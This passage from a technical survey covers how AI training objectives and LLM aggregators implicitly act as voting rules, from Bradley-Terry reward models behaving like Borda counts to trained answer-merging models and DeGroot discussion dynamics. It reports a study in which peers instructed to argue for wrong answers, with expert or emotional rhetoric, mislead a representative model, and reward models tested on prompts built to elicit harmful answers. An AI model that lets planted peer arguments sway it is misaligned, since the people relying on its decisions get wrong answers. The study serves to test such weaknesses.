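The network has the lowest total of any rule tested, but Borda, which takes one line to state, is only 0.4 points behind. As with the satisfaction averages in the previous experiment, the total depends on which axioms are included. The single transferable vote, a version of instant runoff for several winners, never violates Dummett's condition and ranks below Borda mainly because of the Condorcet column. A designer who mainly wants minorities to get a place on the shortlist would have good reason to prefer it.

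Each of the 13 axioms can be checked by a program on a single profile, so the totals leave out neutrality, monotonicity and participation. Caiata and colleagues rename the options at random in the training data to make the data neutral, but the same method failed to ensure neutrality in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's second experiment. The training targets also aren't fully neutral, because a fixed order of the options breaks ties between equally good sets of winners.

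Some of the 13 axioms imply others, so Caiata and colleagues trained a second network on only the six from which the rest follow. It violated even those six more often than the network trained on all 13 did, at a rate of 6.9% compared with 2.8%. The weaker axioms apparently help training on profiles where the stronger ones cannot all hold.

Networks trained on a mixture of the artificial profiles had a violation rate of 10.2% on real rankings from a public collection, compared with 30.3% for random winners. Both rates were higher than on artificial profiles, but the networks' rate rose proportionally more, from about 7% of the random rate to about a third of it. Caiata and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training mixture and the real data.

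They also looked for a simpler way to improve on Borda, which gives each place on a ballot a fixed number of points. A search program adjusted the points and, after a few steps, reliably found versions with slightly fewer violations. These rules are also trained, but for seven options each has seven parameters, compared with roughly 300,000 in the network, so anyone can read the seven numbers and recount the votes by hand.

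## Which voting rule is hidden in a training objective?

Researchers trained the networks in the previous section to vote, but other AI systems combine conflicting judgments even though nobody chose a voting rule. If the training examples come from sources that disagree, no system can fit them all, and the loss function determines which judgments the system overrides. An and Du therefore describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

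### How reward learning becomes a Borda count

A reward model gives a numerical score to a chatbot's response. To train one, developers show people or AI judges two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce responses with high scores. When the judges are human, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a response with score r(a) beats one with score r(b) with probability

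P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The probability that a beats b depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when a leads by 1. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by maximising the sum of n(a, b) × log P(a beats b) over all ordered pairs, where n(a, b) is the number of times a beat b.

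Suppose the judges compare every pair N times. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so for every response a

sum over b of n(a, b) = N × (sum over b of P(a beats b))

The left side is the number of comparisons response a won, and the right side is the number the model predicts it would win. If one response has a higher score than another, it also has more predicted wins, because it has a better chance against each of the remaining responses and a better than even chance against the other one. Since the two sides are equal, it must have more actual wins too. The scores therefore rank the responses by total wins, which are their Borda points if every judge compares every pair according to a ranking.

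In the 25-agent profile from the first section, A has 20 wins, B has 28 and C has 27. The fitted scores are −0.27 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.11 for C, so a chatbot trained on them would learn to answer B, although a majority prefers C.

| Comparison | Agents' preferences | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 64% | 60.6% |
| C over A | 56% | 59.4% |
| C over B | 52% | 48.6% |

The model has only one score per option, so it cannot match all three percentages. It gets C's narrow majority over B wrong, which lets it fit the other two percentages better.

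Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training produces the Borda order if data is unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the reward model can give any response any score. The result still holds if training penalises large scores to stop the score of a response that wins every comparison from growing without limit.

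The condition on pairs is easy to violate. If the 25 agents compare B with C more than twice as often as they compare the other pairs, C gets the highest score instead of B. Whoever selects the comparisons can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's preferences.

Adding an option can have the same effect. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green to blue, and three prefer blue to red to green. A majority ranks blue first, but red gets the highest score. Red beats blue on two ballots and green on all five, for seven wins, while blue beats each of the others on three ballots, for six. Without green in the data, blue would come first by three wins to two.

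The Borda order can even conflict with both majority preference and average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option A is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Option B is worth 3 points to 90% of people and 1 point to the others, and option C is worth 2 points to everyone. A has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. But B wins more individual comparisons in total because 90% of people prefer it to C, so the reward model ranks B first.

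Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the judges' choices but isn't given to the reward model as input. The judges' identity is one example, and the instructions they receive can be another. A public dataset from the AI company Anthropic mixes comparisons by helpfulness with comparisons by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data gave the harmful answer the higher score for 52.4% of these prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness data for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. This shows that pooling the data settles a conflict between two objectives without anyone deciding how. It doesn't test the Borda theorem, because the two halves of the dataset contain different comparisons.

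Their alternative method estimates a range of scores for each response and judges the response by the bottom of that range. In effect, a response has to be acceptable under nearly every hidden context. One version of this method cut the figure from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points.

### Rewards that depend on features

A real reward model computes each response's score from features of the text, so responses with the same features get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that finer features let the model tell more responses apart but also expose majority cycles that no set of scores can fit. In the three-agent cycle ABC, BCA, CAB, scores that match the two-thirds majorities for A over B and for B over C imply that A beats C 80% of the time, but only one agent in three prefers A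 to C. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often smallest with an intermediate number of features.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examined the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and each voter's ranking also comes from such a sum. They ask for two properties:

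- Pareto optimality, the counterpart of weak Pareto in Arrow's theorem: if every voter ranks a above b, the reward of a is higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking, and some choice of weights produces that ranking, then the learned reward produces it too.

Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality when rewards are unrestricted, as Borda does. When rewards must be linear, it fails Pareto optimality, as does training with any other convex loss that penalises wrong orderings in the usual way, including the exponential and hinge losses.

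In a small example of this, three agents rank four responses with two features each. Agents 1 and 2 rank them by the sum of the features, while agent 3 ranks them by the first feature alone, preferring lower values.

| Response | Features | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| X | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.002, 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0002 |

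All three agents prefer Z to Y, but the learned reward puts Y ahead. Y and Z are almost identical, so their order hardly affects the loss. The disputed comparisons with W and X determine the weights, which are about 0.35 for the first feature and 0.18 for the second. The learned ranking also violates majority consistency, because it differs from WXZY, the ranking that two of the three agents share.

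The same weights that produce a reward difference of only 0.0002 here will also score responses that nobody has compared. A new response with features −2 and 3 differs from Y in the same direction, but by a thousand times as much. All three agents would prefer it to Y, and its reward would be −0.17.

Ge and colleagues first tried penalising only disagreements with the majority on each pair. This restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, and they prove that no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee the latter. Ordinary Copeland does satisfy both properties, but its ranking may be one that no weights can produce. Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, adapts it:

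1. Consider only rankings that some choice of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Give first place to the option with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking.
3. Fill second place in the same way, given the first, and continue down the list.

The rule satisfies both properties. It also ranks a majority's first choice first, and moving a winner up in a voter's ranking can't make it lose. A computer can find the ranking efficiently, but it needs the majority preference and any unanimous preference for each pair of responses. If there are many responses, these preferences would have to come from sampling.

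Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a more flexible reward model can still violate Pareto optimality. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. The counterexamples get larger as the model does, and the one for polynomials of degree 10 uses 112 responses. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore respect the unanimous preferences in a given dataset, but no fixed polynomial degree guarantees this for every dataset.

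Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, even for responses outside the training data, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the compared responses are always equally far apart. The voters in their model are principles such as helpfulness and honesty. This makes Pareto optimality a more useful requirement, since it applies only when all voters agree, and three principles agree far more often than thousands of people do.

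Majority consistency still fails with such data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of votes favour one direction and 49% another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first completely, and a shift of two points reverses the result. A compromise between the two directions may be preferable.

### Losses that count disagreements

Another approach keeps ordinary training but replaces the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes one loss that approximates Copeland's rule and one that approximates Kemeny's. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences on the ballots. In the 25-agent profile, CBA contradicts 12 + 11 + 9 = 32 preferences and BCA contradicts 33, so C comes first.

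For a comparison that a won against b, let Δ = r(a) − r(b). The losses are

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | log(1 + e^(−Δ)) |
| Soft Kemeny | 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ)) |
| Soft Copeland | −tanh(β(1/(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)) − 1/2)) + (λ/2)Δ² |

Under Bradley-Terry, the penalty for a wrong order keeps growing with the gap between the scores. The soft Kemeny loss never exceeds 1. As τ shrinks, it approaches 0 for each comparison the scores order correctly and 1 for each one they order wrongly. An and colleagues prove that the best scores then approach a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest equivalent the reward model can represent.

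Their case for the soft Copeland loss is weaker. They prove that it orders any pair by majority when that pair is considered alone, but the Bradley-Terry loss does that too. They also prove that a smoothed count of each option's wins approaches the ordinary count. But these are wins according to the learned scores, so the count only reproduces the order of those scores. When β is large and λ is small, the loss is close to −1 for each correctly ordered comparison and 1 for each wrongly ordered one, so minimising the loss again means minimising disagreements, which is Kemeny's rule.

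Kemeny and Copeland both pick the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, which means many tests don't distinguish them. An and colleagues ran simulations with five, seven or nine options, where each option's score could vary independently of the others. When the comparisons came from several groups with different preferences, Bradley-Terry often failed to pick the Condorcet winner. Soft Kemeny always picked it, and soft Copeland did so when the majorities were stable.

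Both new losses are harder to minimise than the Bradley-Terry loss because they flatten out when the model gets a comparison badly wrong, as well as when it is clearly right, so training gets almost no signal to correct bad mistakes. An and colleagues also list Pareto optimality as a property of both, but Ge and colleagues found that Kemeny's rule loses this property when rewards must be linear.

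### Adding up the values of a team

A different kind of aggregation occurs in cooperative reinforcement learning, where several agents learn to act together for one shared reward. Each agent i has a network that estimates a value Qᵢ for each of its possible actions. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), a method from 2017, add these up:

Q_team = Q₁ + … + Qₙ

Training adjusts the agents' networks until the sum predicts the team's future reward. QMIX, from 2018, replaces the sum with a small mixing network:

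h = g(|W₁(s)|q + b₁(s)), Q_team = |W₂(s)|h + b₂(s)

Here q is the list of the agents' values, s is the state of the environment and g is an increasing function. Further networks compute the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ from the state. Because the absolute values rule out negative weights, the team value never falls when one agent's value rises. The team value is therefore highest when each agent takes the action it values most, so nobody has to search through the combinations of actions. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations but only 50 individual values.

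In both methods, the values are estimates that training fits to a shared reward, not preferences collected from anyone. Both formulas could still be read mathematically as aggregation rules if all agents assigned values to the same options and the option with the highest team value won.

VDN and QMIX would both be monotonic, because raising one agent's value for the winner can't lower the winner's team value and leaves the other options unchanged. VDN would also satisfy the Pareto principle, because if every agent values one option more than another, that option has the larger sum. Under QMIX, that option's team value is only guaranteed to be at least as large as the other's. If every agent's weight is zero in some state, all options tie, and a tie-break could pick one that every agent values less than another.

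VDN and QMIX differ on anonymity, which requires that the outcome not depend on which agent submitted which values. Suppose agent 1 values X at 4 and Y at 1, while agents 2 and 3 each value X at 1 and Y at 2. The VDN sum is 6 for X and 5 for Y, so X wins, and it still wins if the agents swap values. If QMIX has learned weights of 0.2, 1 and 1 for agents 1, 2 and 3 in this state, Y wins by 4.2 to 2.8. But if agents 1 and 2 swap their values, X wins by 5.2 to 3.4.

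In another state the weights could favour agent 1. That may well be sensible, for example if agent 1 is the goalkeeper and the ball is near the goal, but QMIX doesn't require the differences to even out. VDN can also treat agents unequally in practice. If training gives one agent values between 0 and 10 and the others values between 0 and 1, that agent will usually decide the sum.

In normal use, these rules don't have to resolve any conflict. Each agent values only its own actions, so if each takes its highest-valued action, no agent ranks another combination higher. The constraint causes trouble when the best action for one agent depends on what another does. Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same plan, A or B, and 0 otherwise. If the first agent values A at least as much as B, QMIX must rate A at least as highly as B for that agent whatever its partner does, which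 is wrong when the partner chooses B. The team can still learn to choose A, but QMIX can't represent that both choosing B would be just as good.

### How well voting theory fits training

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn against applying results about elections directly to reward learning. An election has a fixed list of candidates, usually assumes that each voter ranks all of them, and produces a winner. In reward learning, the possible responses are unlimited and each evaluator sees only a few. Training produces a scoring function that must also work for responses nobody has written yet. The evaluators also may not represent the people who will use the system.

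Some axioms therefore need new wording, and others have no clear equivalent. Unanimity can become a requirement that if everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than some margin, the preferred response's reward must also be higher by more than that margin. The rule that a majority's first choice should win has no obvious counterpart when the aim is not to pick a single winner.

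Rewording an axiom can also change its meaning. Dai and Fleisig define Condorcet consistency using the average strength of preferences across the population. If 60% of people prefer a to b by 1 point and 40% prefer b to a by 2 points, the average favours b, but Condorcet's criterion favours a because a majority prefers it.

Their warning is a good reason not to say that every chatbot trained with RLHF follows the Borda count, since the data are limited, the pairs are not uniformly random and the scores depend on features. Later work addresses part of this problem. Ge and colleagues include features, and Hollender and Kraiczy extend Pareto optimality to unseen responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats whole trained models as the options. It summarises each model as a list of numbers describing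 how it would decide the cases it meets in use, and takes each person's benefit to be a weighted sum of those numbers. All three papers, however, assume that people's preferences are linear in the features.

The objection is much weaker for a small group of agents with a short list of answers. If five AI judges each rank the same six answers and a program fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the resulting comparisons, every pair appears equally often and every answer can have its own score. The derivation above then applies without unlimited data, and the program is running a Borda count.

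## What happens when a language model merges the answers of other agents?

An aggregator model is a language model that reads several agents' answers and produces the final one. Unlike a vote, which uses only the agents' final choices, it can also use their reasoning. If seven agents make the same arithmetic error and an eighth does not, the aggregator can choose the eighth agent's answer. It can also combine the correct first half of one solution with the correct second half of another, producing an answer that no agent proposed.

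The result of a vote depends only on the agents' final answers, but an aggregator's result can depend on anything in their solutions, including a sound proof or a confident tone. In the experiments with designed rules, untrained judges that could read the other agents' output often did worse than a simple vote. Researchers have since trained models to merge answers.

### Training a model to merge solutions

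Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained an aggregator called AggLM from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. Qwen3-1.7B also generated 128 candidate solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, which were divided into sets of eight. AggLM reads a problem and one set of solutions, with instructions to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. The prompt also states that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct.

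AggLM is trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. It writes eight merged solutions for each set, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that set because every solution has the same score.

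This makes the choice of training sets important. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues call a set of answers easy if its most common answer is correct and hard otherwise. Training on hard sets alone produces too few rewards. If training includes all the easy sets, which outnumber the hard ones by 2.7 to 1, the model can earn most of its rewards by following the majority. The researchers therefore kept every hard set and added one easy set for every two hard ones. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 41.5% before training to 46.5% with this mix, compared with 41.7% after training on hard sets alone and 43.0% after training on all the sets. Majority voting scored 42.4%. Ratios from one easy set per 20 hard ones to one per two worked about equally well.

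The tests are two editions of AIME and two of HMMT, both American competitions, with 30 problems per edition. The table gives accuracy in per cent for sets of eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Test | One solution | Majority vote | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | Sets with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
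| HMMT 2024 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 44.3 |

Each test has only 30 problems, so a four-point lead is little more than one problem. But AggLM also beat majority voting on all four tests when the candidates came from a larger model, by 1 to 8 points, and when they came from the small model with its reasoning switched off, by 4 to 12 points. The gains were largest when few of the eight candidates shared the most common answer, so that a correct answer could easily be in the minority. When most of the eight agreed, AggLM and the vote did about equally well. Training the solver on the same problems instead helped much less, so the gain does not come simply from more training on mathematics.

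### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

AggLM sometimes finds an answer that none of the candidates contains. In one example, the candidates gave wrong answers such as 15, 28 and 508, and AggLM worked out the correct one, 510, though its reasoning expresses concern about the disagreement.

This ability has a cost. Qwen3-1.7B, working alone with its reasoning switched on, solves 50.9% of the AIME 2024 problems. When AggLM, which is built on the same model, read eight solutions written without reasoning, it solved only 30.0%. That was far better than the 18.1% from a vote on those solutions, but the poor candidates seem to have held it back. (Merging is cheaper, however. In the main experiments it took about a third as many tokens as solving a problem from scratch.)

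At about the same time, Qi, Ye and colleagues trained a similar model, the Sample Set Aggregator (SSA), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025). SSA reads five candidate answers, and in training it received a full reward for a correct answer and a small one for correct formatting. The largest version, with three billion parameters, averaged 56.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.7% for majority voting. When the candidates came from a Llama model, its lead over majority voting was 2.5 points. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues describe SSA's gains as modest and credit their own to a reasoning model and balanced training sets. But the gains are hard to compare because the two projects used different tests.

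SSA mostly selects one of the candidates' answers. It solved 39.8% of a set of Olympiad problems, and on 34.9% of the problems it did so by copying a candidate's correct answer. Qi and colleagues inspected the correct answers that seemed new across their tests and found that most were already in the candidates, in a format that the program had failed to recognise. During training, SSA's outputs also shrank until it often just repeated the template for its reasoning without doing any. A version trained to answer immediately did almost as well.

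An aggregator that barely reasons may be counting answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, tested this on questions where four to seven of eight candidates were correct. They swapped the final answers between correct and incorrect solutions, leaving the reasoning unchanged, so that most candidates ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 64 points for an aggregator trained by reinforcement learning and by up to 52 points for an untrained one. Both evidently relied on the stated answers, either by counting them or by trusting each solution's last line. The result may not carry over to AggLM, because the trained aggregator in this test was a different one, and on harder sets it was less accurate on average than an untrained aggregator that reasoned first.

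TTT-Consolidate, the method Wu and colleagues propose, lost only 5 to 17 points. For each question, it briefly trains a small set of added weights to predict the candidates' reasoning, and the adjusted model then answers with only the question in its prompt. When all eight candidates were wrong, the four-billion-parameter version was right about 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the best ordinary aggregator. Some of this accuracy may come from the model solving the problem by itself, since the same model with a long reasoning budget and no candidates did about five points better.

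### Auditing the points where agents diverge

AgentAuditor, from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, has a model judge the agents' disagreements rather than their complete solutions:

1. Split each solution into steps, and represent the meaning of each step as a list of numbers.
2. Insert the solutions into a tree one after another. A step that is similar enough to one already in that position joins it, and any other step starts a new branch.
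3. At each fork, show the judge the shared steps before it, the next few steps on each branch and the number of agents behind each branch.
4. Follow the branch the judge picks to the next fork, and so on to a final answer. (An optional setting keeps several branches and compares their answers at the end.)

In one example, three agents calculate how many pizzas six friends will eat. One adds cheese and pepperoni slices together even though the two kinds of pizza are cut into different numbers of slices, and another counts the host as a seventh eater. Both mistakes are easy to see at the step where the agents' reasoning diverges, but hard to spot from a final total alone.

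The judge learns from questions with known answers. Each training example pairs a branch that led to the correct answer with one that did not, and training raises the probability of choosing the correct branch relative to the other. Yang and colleagues balance the examples so that popularity does not predict correctness, and they vary the order of the branches.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for groups of three small models. The first four rows are averages over four multi-agent systems.

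| Test | Majority vote | Ordinary model judge | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 83.3 | 87.6 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 17.8 | 18.1 | 22.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.3 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 29.8 | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 59.9 | 58.5 | 63.4 |

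On the last two tests, the tree beat majority voting by 2.5 and 1.1 points even with an untrained judge, and training the judge added another 1.9 and 2.4 points. The gain is smaller when the agents are stronger. With Qwen2.5-7B agents, it was only 0.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K.

An aggregator that overrules majorities has to rescue more correct minorities than it ruins correct majorities. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor kept 97.3% of correct majority answers and found the correct answer in 65.4% of cases where only a minority had it. It therefore beats voting if there is at least one question of the second kind for every 24 of the first. The ordinary judge kept 89.6% and rescued 6.7%, so it would need about three questions of the second kind for every two of the first. (The equivalent figures for AMC, with 81.8% rescued, look impressive but seem to rest on only about 11 questions.)

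AgentAuditor chooses only among existing answers, so it cannot correct the majority when no agent has the right answer. No agent had it in 83% of the cases where the majority was wrong on MuSiQue, and in 76% of such cases on TriviaQA.

### What sways a model that reads arguments

In the experiments described so far, the candidates were honest attempts. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies a "representative agent" that reads five peers' answers, some from peers told to argue for a particular wrong option. The table shows the representative's accuracy in per cent as the number of these misleading peers rises. The science questions come from MMLU-Pro, and the other columns use a test of social bias about race and ethnicity. In the ambiguous version of that test, the text does not settle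 the question and the correct answer is "unknown". In the clear version, the text gives the answer. The misleading peers are copies of GPT-4o throughout.

| Misleading peers | GPT-4o, science | GPT-4o, ambiguous | GPT-4o, clear | o4-mini, ambiguous | o4-mini, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
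| 3 | 41.2 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 66.8 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 47.4 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 51.6 | 27.8 | 71.7 |

Ko and colleagues compare this to human conformity, and even o4-mini, a reasoning model, is swayed by the misleading peers. But a majority vote would do worse, because the misleading peers all argue for the same option and would win every time once there were three of them. The instructions also encourage deference by requiring the representative to base its answer on the other agents' responses and not to explain its reason.

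More capable peers were usually more persuasive, even though the representative was never told which model had written what. With three misleading peers, Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when the peers were copies of itself and 22.6% when they were the larger Qwen2.5 14B. However, the stronger GPT-4o misled it slightly less than Qwen2.5 14B did. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by models from their own family.

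When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on the clear questions of the bias test and almost nothing on the ambiguous ones, while the smaller model lost 3 to 4 points on both. Three peers who stressed their expertise or presented formal-looking logic lowered the larger model's MMLU-Pro scores further. On ambiguous questions, these styles and emotional appeals each lowered its score by up to 7 points. Such rhetoric made the peers no more persuasive to the smaller model, and occasionally less so.

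A vote is unaffected by all this because it counts only the answers. Still, none of this violates anonymity, because if two peers exchange their complete texts, the representative receives the same texts in a different order.

### Order and anonymity

An aggregator violates anonymity if reordering the agents' answers changes its own answer. *MOC* (2026), a study of communication between agents, explains that this can easily happen with a language model because, unlike a sum or an average, it reads its input as a sequence. A message's position can therefore affect how much attention it gets.

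The most direct measurement comes from AgentAuditor. Shuffling the branches changed 11.9% of its decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA. Accuracy moved by less than one point, from which Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge responds to content. But stable accuracy does not establish anonymity, because changes for the better and for the worse cancel out. The definition in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation, since it asks only that average performance stay about the same in every order. (Some of AgentAuditor's changed decisions may be random, because the judge's answers can vary slightly from run to run.)

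The tree itself can also depend on the order of the agents, which the shuffling test does not cover. Suppose agent B's step resembles both A's and C's, but A's and C's do not resemble each other. Depending on which solution enters the tree first, B can join either A's branch or C's, which changes the reported support from two against one to one against two.

*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) found that a model summarising five agents' responses did better when the most accurate agents' responses came last than when they came first. In a related task, *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) had 15 models draw one conclusion from a set of labelled texts, and reordering the texts changed accuracy by up to about 90 points. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which had two models summarise up to 1,000 public comments, found no consistent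 trend between a comment's place in the list and how well the summary represented it.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often reordering the candidates changes AggLM's or SSA's answer. SSA's training shuffles the candidates, which may make it less sensitive to their order but doesn't guarantee this. Ko and colleagues shuffled the peers' answers to keep order effects out of their results, so they did not measure those effects. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which uses a model to judge solutions to visual puzzles, always shows the judge its candidates in the same order and lists the possible order bias as a limitation.

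Some fixes are cheap. A program can remove the agents' names and shuffle the texts before each run, as Qiu and Gill's tutoring system does, although a single run can still depend on the draw. Sorting the texts alphabetically makes the input identical however the agents are numbered, at the price of giving some answers a fixed position. TTT-Consolidate avoids the problem in another way. Its training loss for question Q and candidate solutions R₁ to Rₙ is

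L = −log P(R₁ | Q) − … − log P(Rₙ | Q)

Reordering the candidates leaves this sum, and so the adjusted weights, unchanged apart from rounding.

An aggregator can also favour an answer because of which agent wrote it. In an example from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), which describes an early system of this kind, the aggregator clearly preferred the response its own model had written. Telling an aggregator how accurate each agent usually is deliberately violates anonymity, much as log-odds weights do. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents*, giving the aggregator this information helped on two tests and hurt on a third.

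### Labels, positions and neutrality

Neutrality can be tested on a multiple-choice question by renaming or reordering the options in the question and in every agent's text, then checking that the aggregator still picks the same option. Nobody appears to have done this with a trained aggregator, and the nearest evidence comes from single models answering alone. In *Maya a1* (2026), a recent 31-billion-parameter model changed its choice on 0% to 2.4% of items when the researchers rotated lists of three or five options. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), however, found that models increasingly favoured options near the top as lists grew longer, and a control with reversed numbering suggested that this was due to the options' position rather than their labels.

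Neutrality hardly makes sense as a requirement for open-ended questions. If we replace every agent's answer of "510" with "508", the agents' reasoning no longer supports the answer, and a good aggregator should detect the mismatch. The aggregator's knowledge of the subject acts like the prior odds in the log-odds formula.

There is even less evidence on other axioms. These aggregators usually receive one answer from each agent and no rankings, so Condorcet consistency and independence do not apply. A monotonicity test would give an answer one more supporter and check that this never makes it lose. Ko and colleagues' averages mostly move in the expected direction, but averages can hide violations in individual cases.

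### Overruling a unanimous group

If every agent gives the same answer, the Pareto principle requires the aggregator to return it. AgentAuditor always does so, because it steps in only when final answers differ. On MuSiQue the agents were unanimous on 40% of questions, but only 38% of those answers matched the answer key. Following the principle therefore meant accepting a wrong answer on about a quarter of all questions.

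Ko and colleagues' experiment with five misleading peers comes close to a direct test of the Pareto principle, which requires a collective decision to respect a unanimous preference. The peers all favored a wrong answer, so the representative could be right only by overruling them. On the bias test, GPT-4o did so in 24% of ambiguous cases and 52% of clear ones, and o4-mini did so in 28% and 72%. Gemma3 12B did so in fewer than 10%, so it came closest to satisfying the principle and was also the easiest to mislead.

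Overruling a consensus helps if it corrects more answers than it spoils. With no misleading peers, GPT-4o was wrong on only about 1% of the ambiguous questions, so it can rarely have overturned a correct consensus. If these rates held elsewhere, overruling would do more good than harm once more than about 4% of unanimous answers were wrong. They may well not hold, because the peers here were instructed to give wrong answers to questions the representative could easily answer by itself. When honest agents all make the same mistake, a representative built on a similar model is likely to make it too.

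All of this assumes that the question has a correct answer. When the agents only express their users' preferences, there is no such gain. A developer can then prevent the aggregator from overruling a unanimous answer by having the program return that answer directly.

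## What weights do agents give one another when they discuss?

In an open discussion, every agent weighs the others' answers, whereas an aggregator model leaves this to one agent. Each agent reads what the others wrote, revises its own opinion and posts it for the next round. One agent's influence weight on another is the share of the second agent's next opinion that comes from the first agent's opinion. Over several rounds, these weights combine into an aggregation rule, even if no one chose them.

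### A weighted vote that nobody specified

The American statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of this process in 1974. Each agent i has a numerical opinion bᵢ, such as the probability it gives to "yes". In every round it replaces this opinion with a weighted average of all current opinions, including its own:

bᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁b₁(t) + … + wᵢₙbₙ(t)

Each agent's weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and stay the same throughout. Suppose three agents have these weights:

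| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Agent 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Agent 1 initially considers yes 90% likely, and the other two consider it 30% likely. A majority vote at this point would return no. After one round, the opinions are 78%, 54% and 54%, so all three agents favour yes. After two rounds, they are 73.2%, 63.6% and 63.6%, and they eventually converge to 70%.

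The agents' shares in that final opinion, v₁, v₂ and v₃, are those that another round would leave unchanged. For agent 1 this means v₁ = 0.8v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.4v₃. The three shares add up to 1, so 0.6v₁ = 0.4 and v₁ = 2/3. By symmetry, the other two agents get 1/6 each.

Agents 2 and 3 each give themselves more weight than they give agent 1, yet agent 1 ends up with four times the weight of either. Agent 1 hardly changes its opinion, so the others take in nearly the same opinion every round.

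The effective sample size is 1/(v₁² + v₂² + v₃²), which comes to exactly 2. If the agents' errors are independent and equally large on average, the three of them together are only as precise as a plain average of two. (These weights would be ideal if agent 1's errors had a quarter of the others' variance.)

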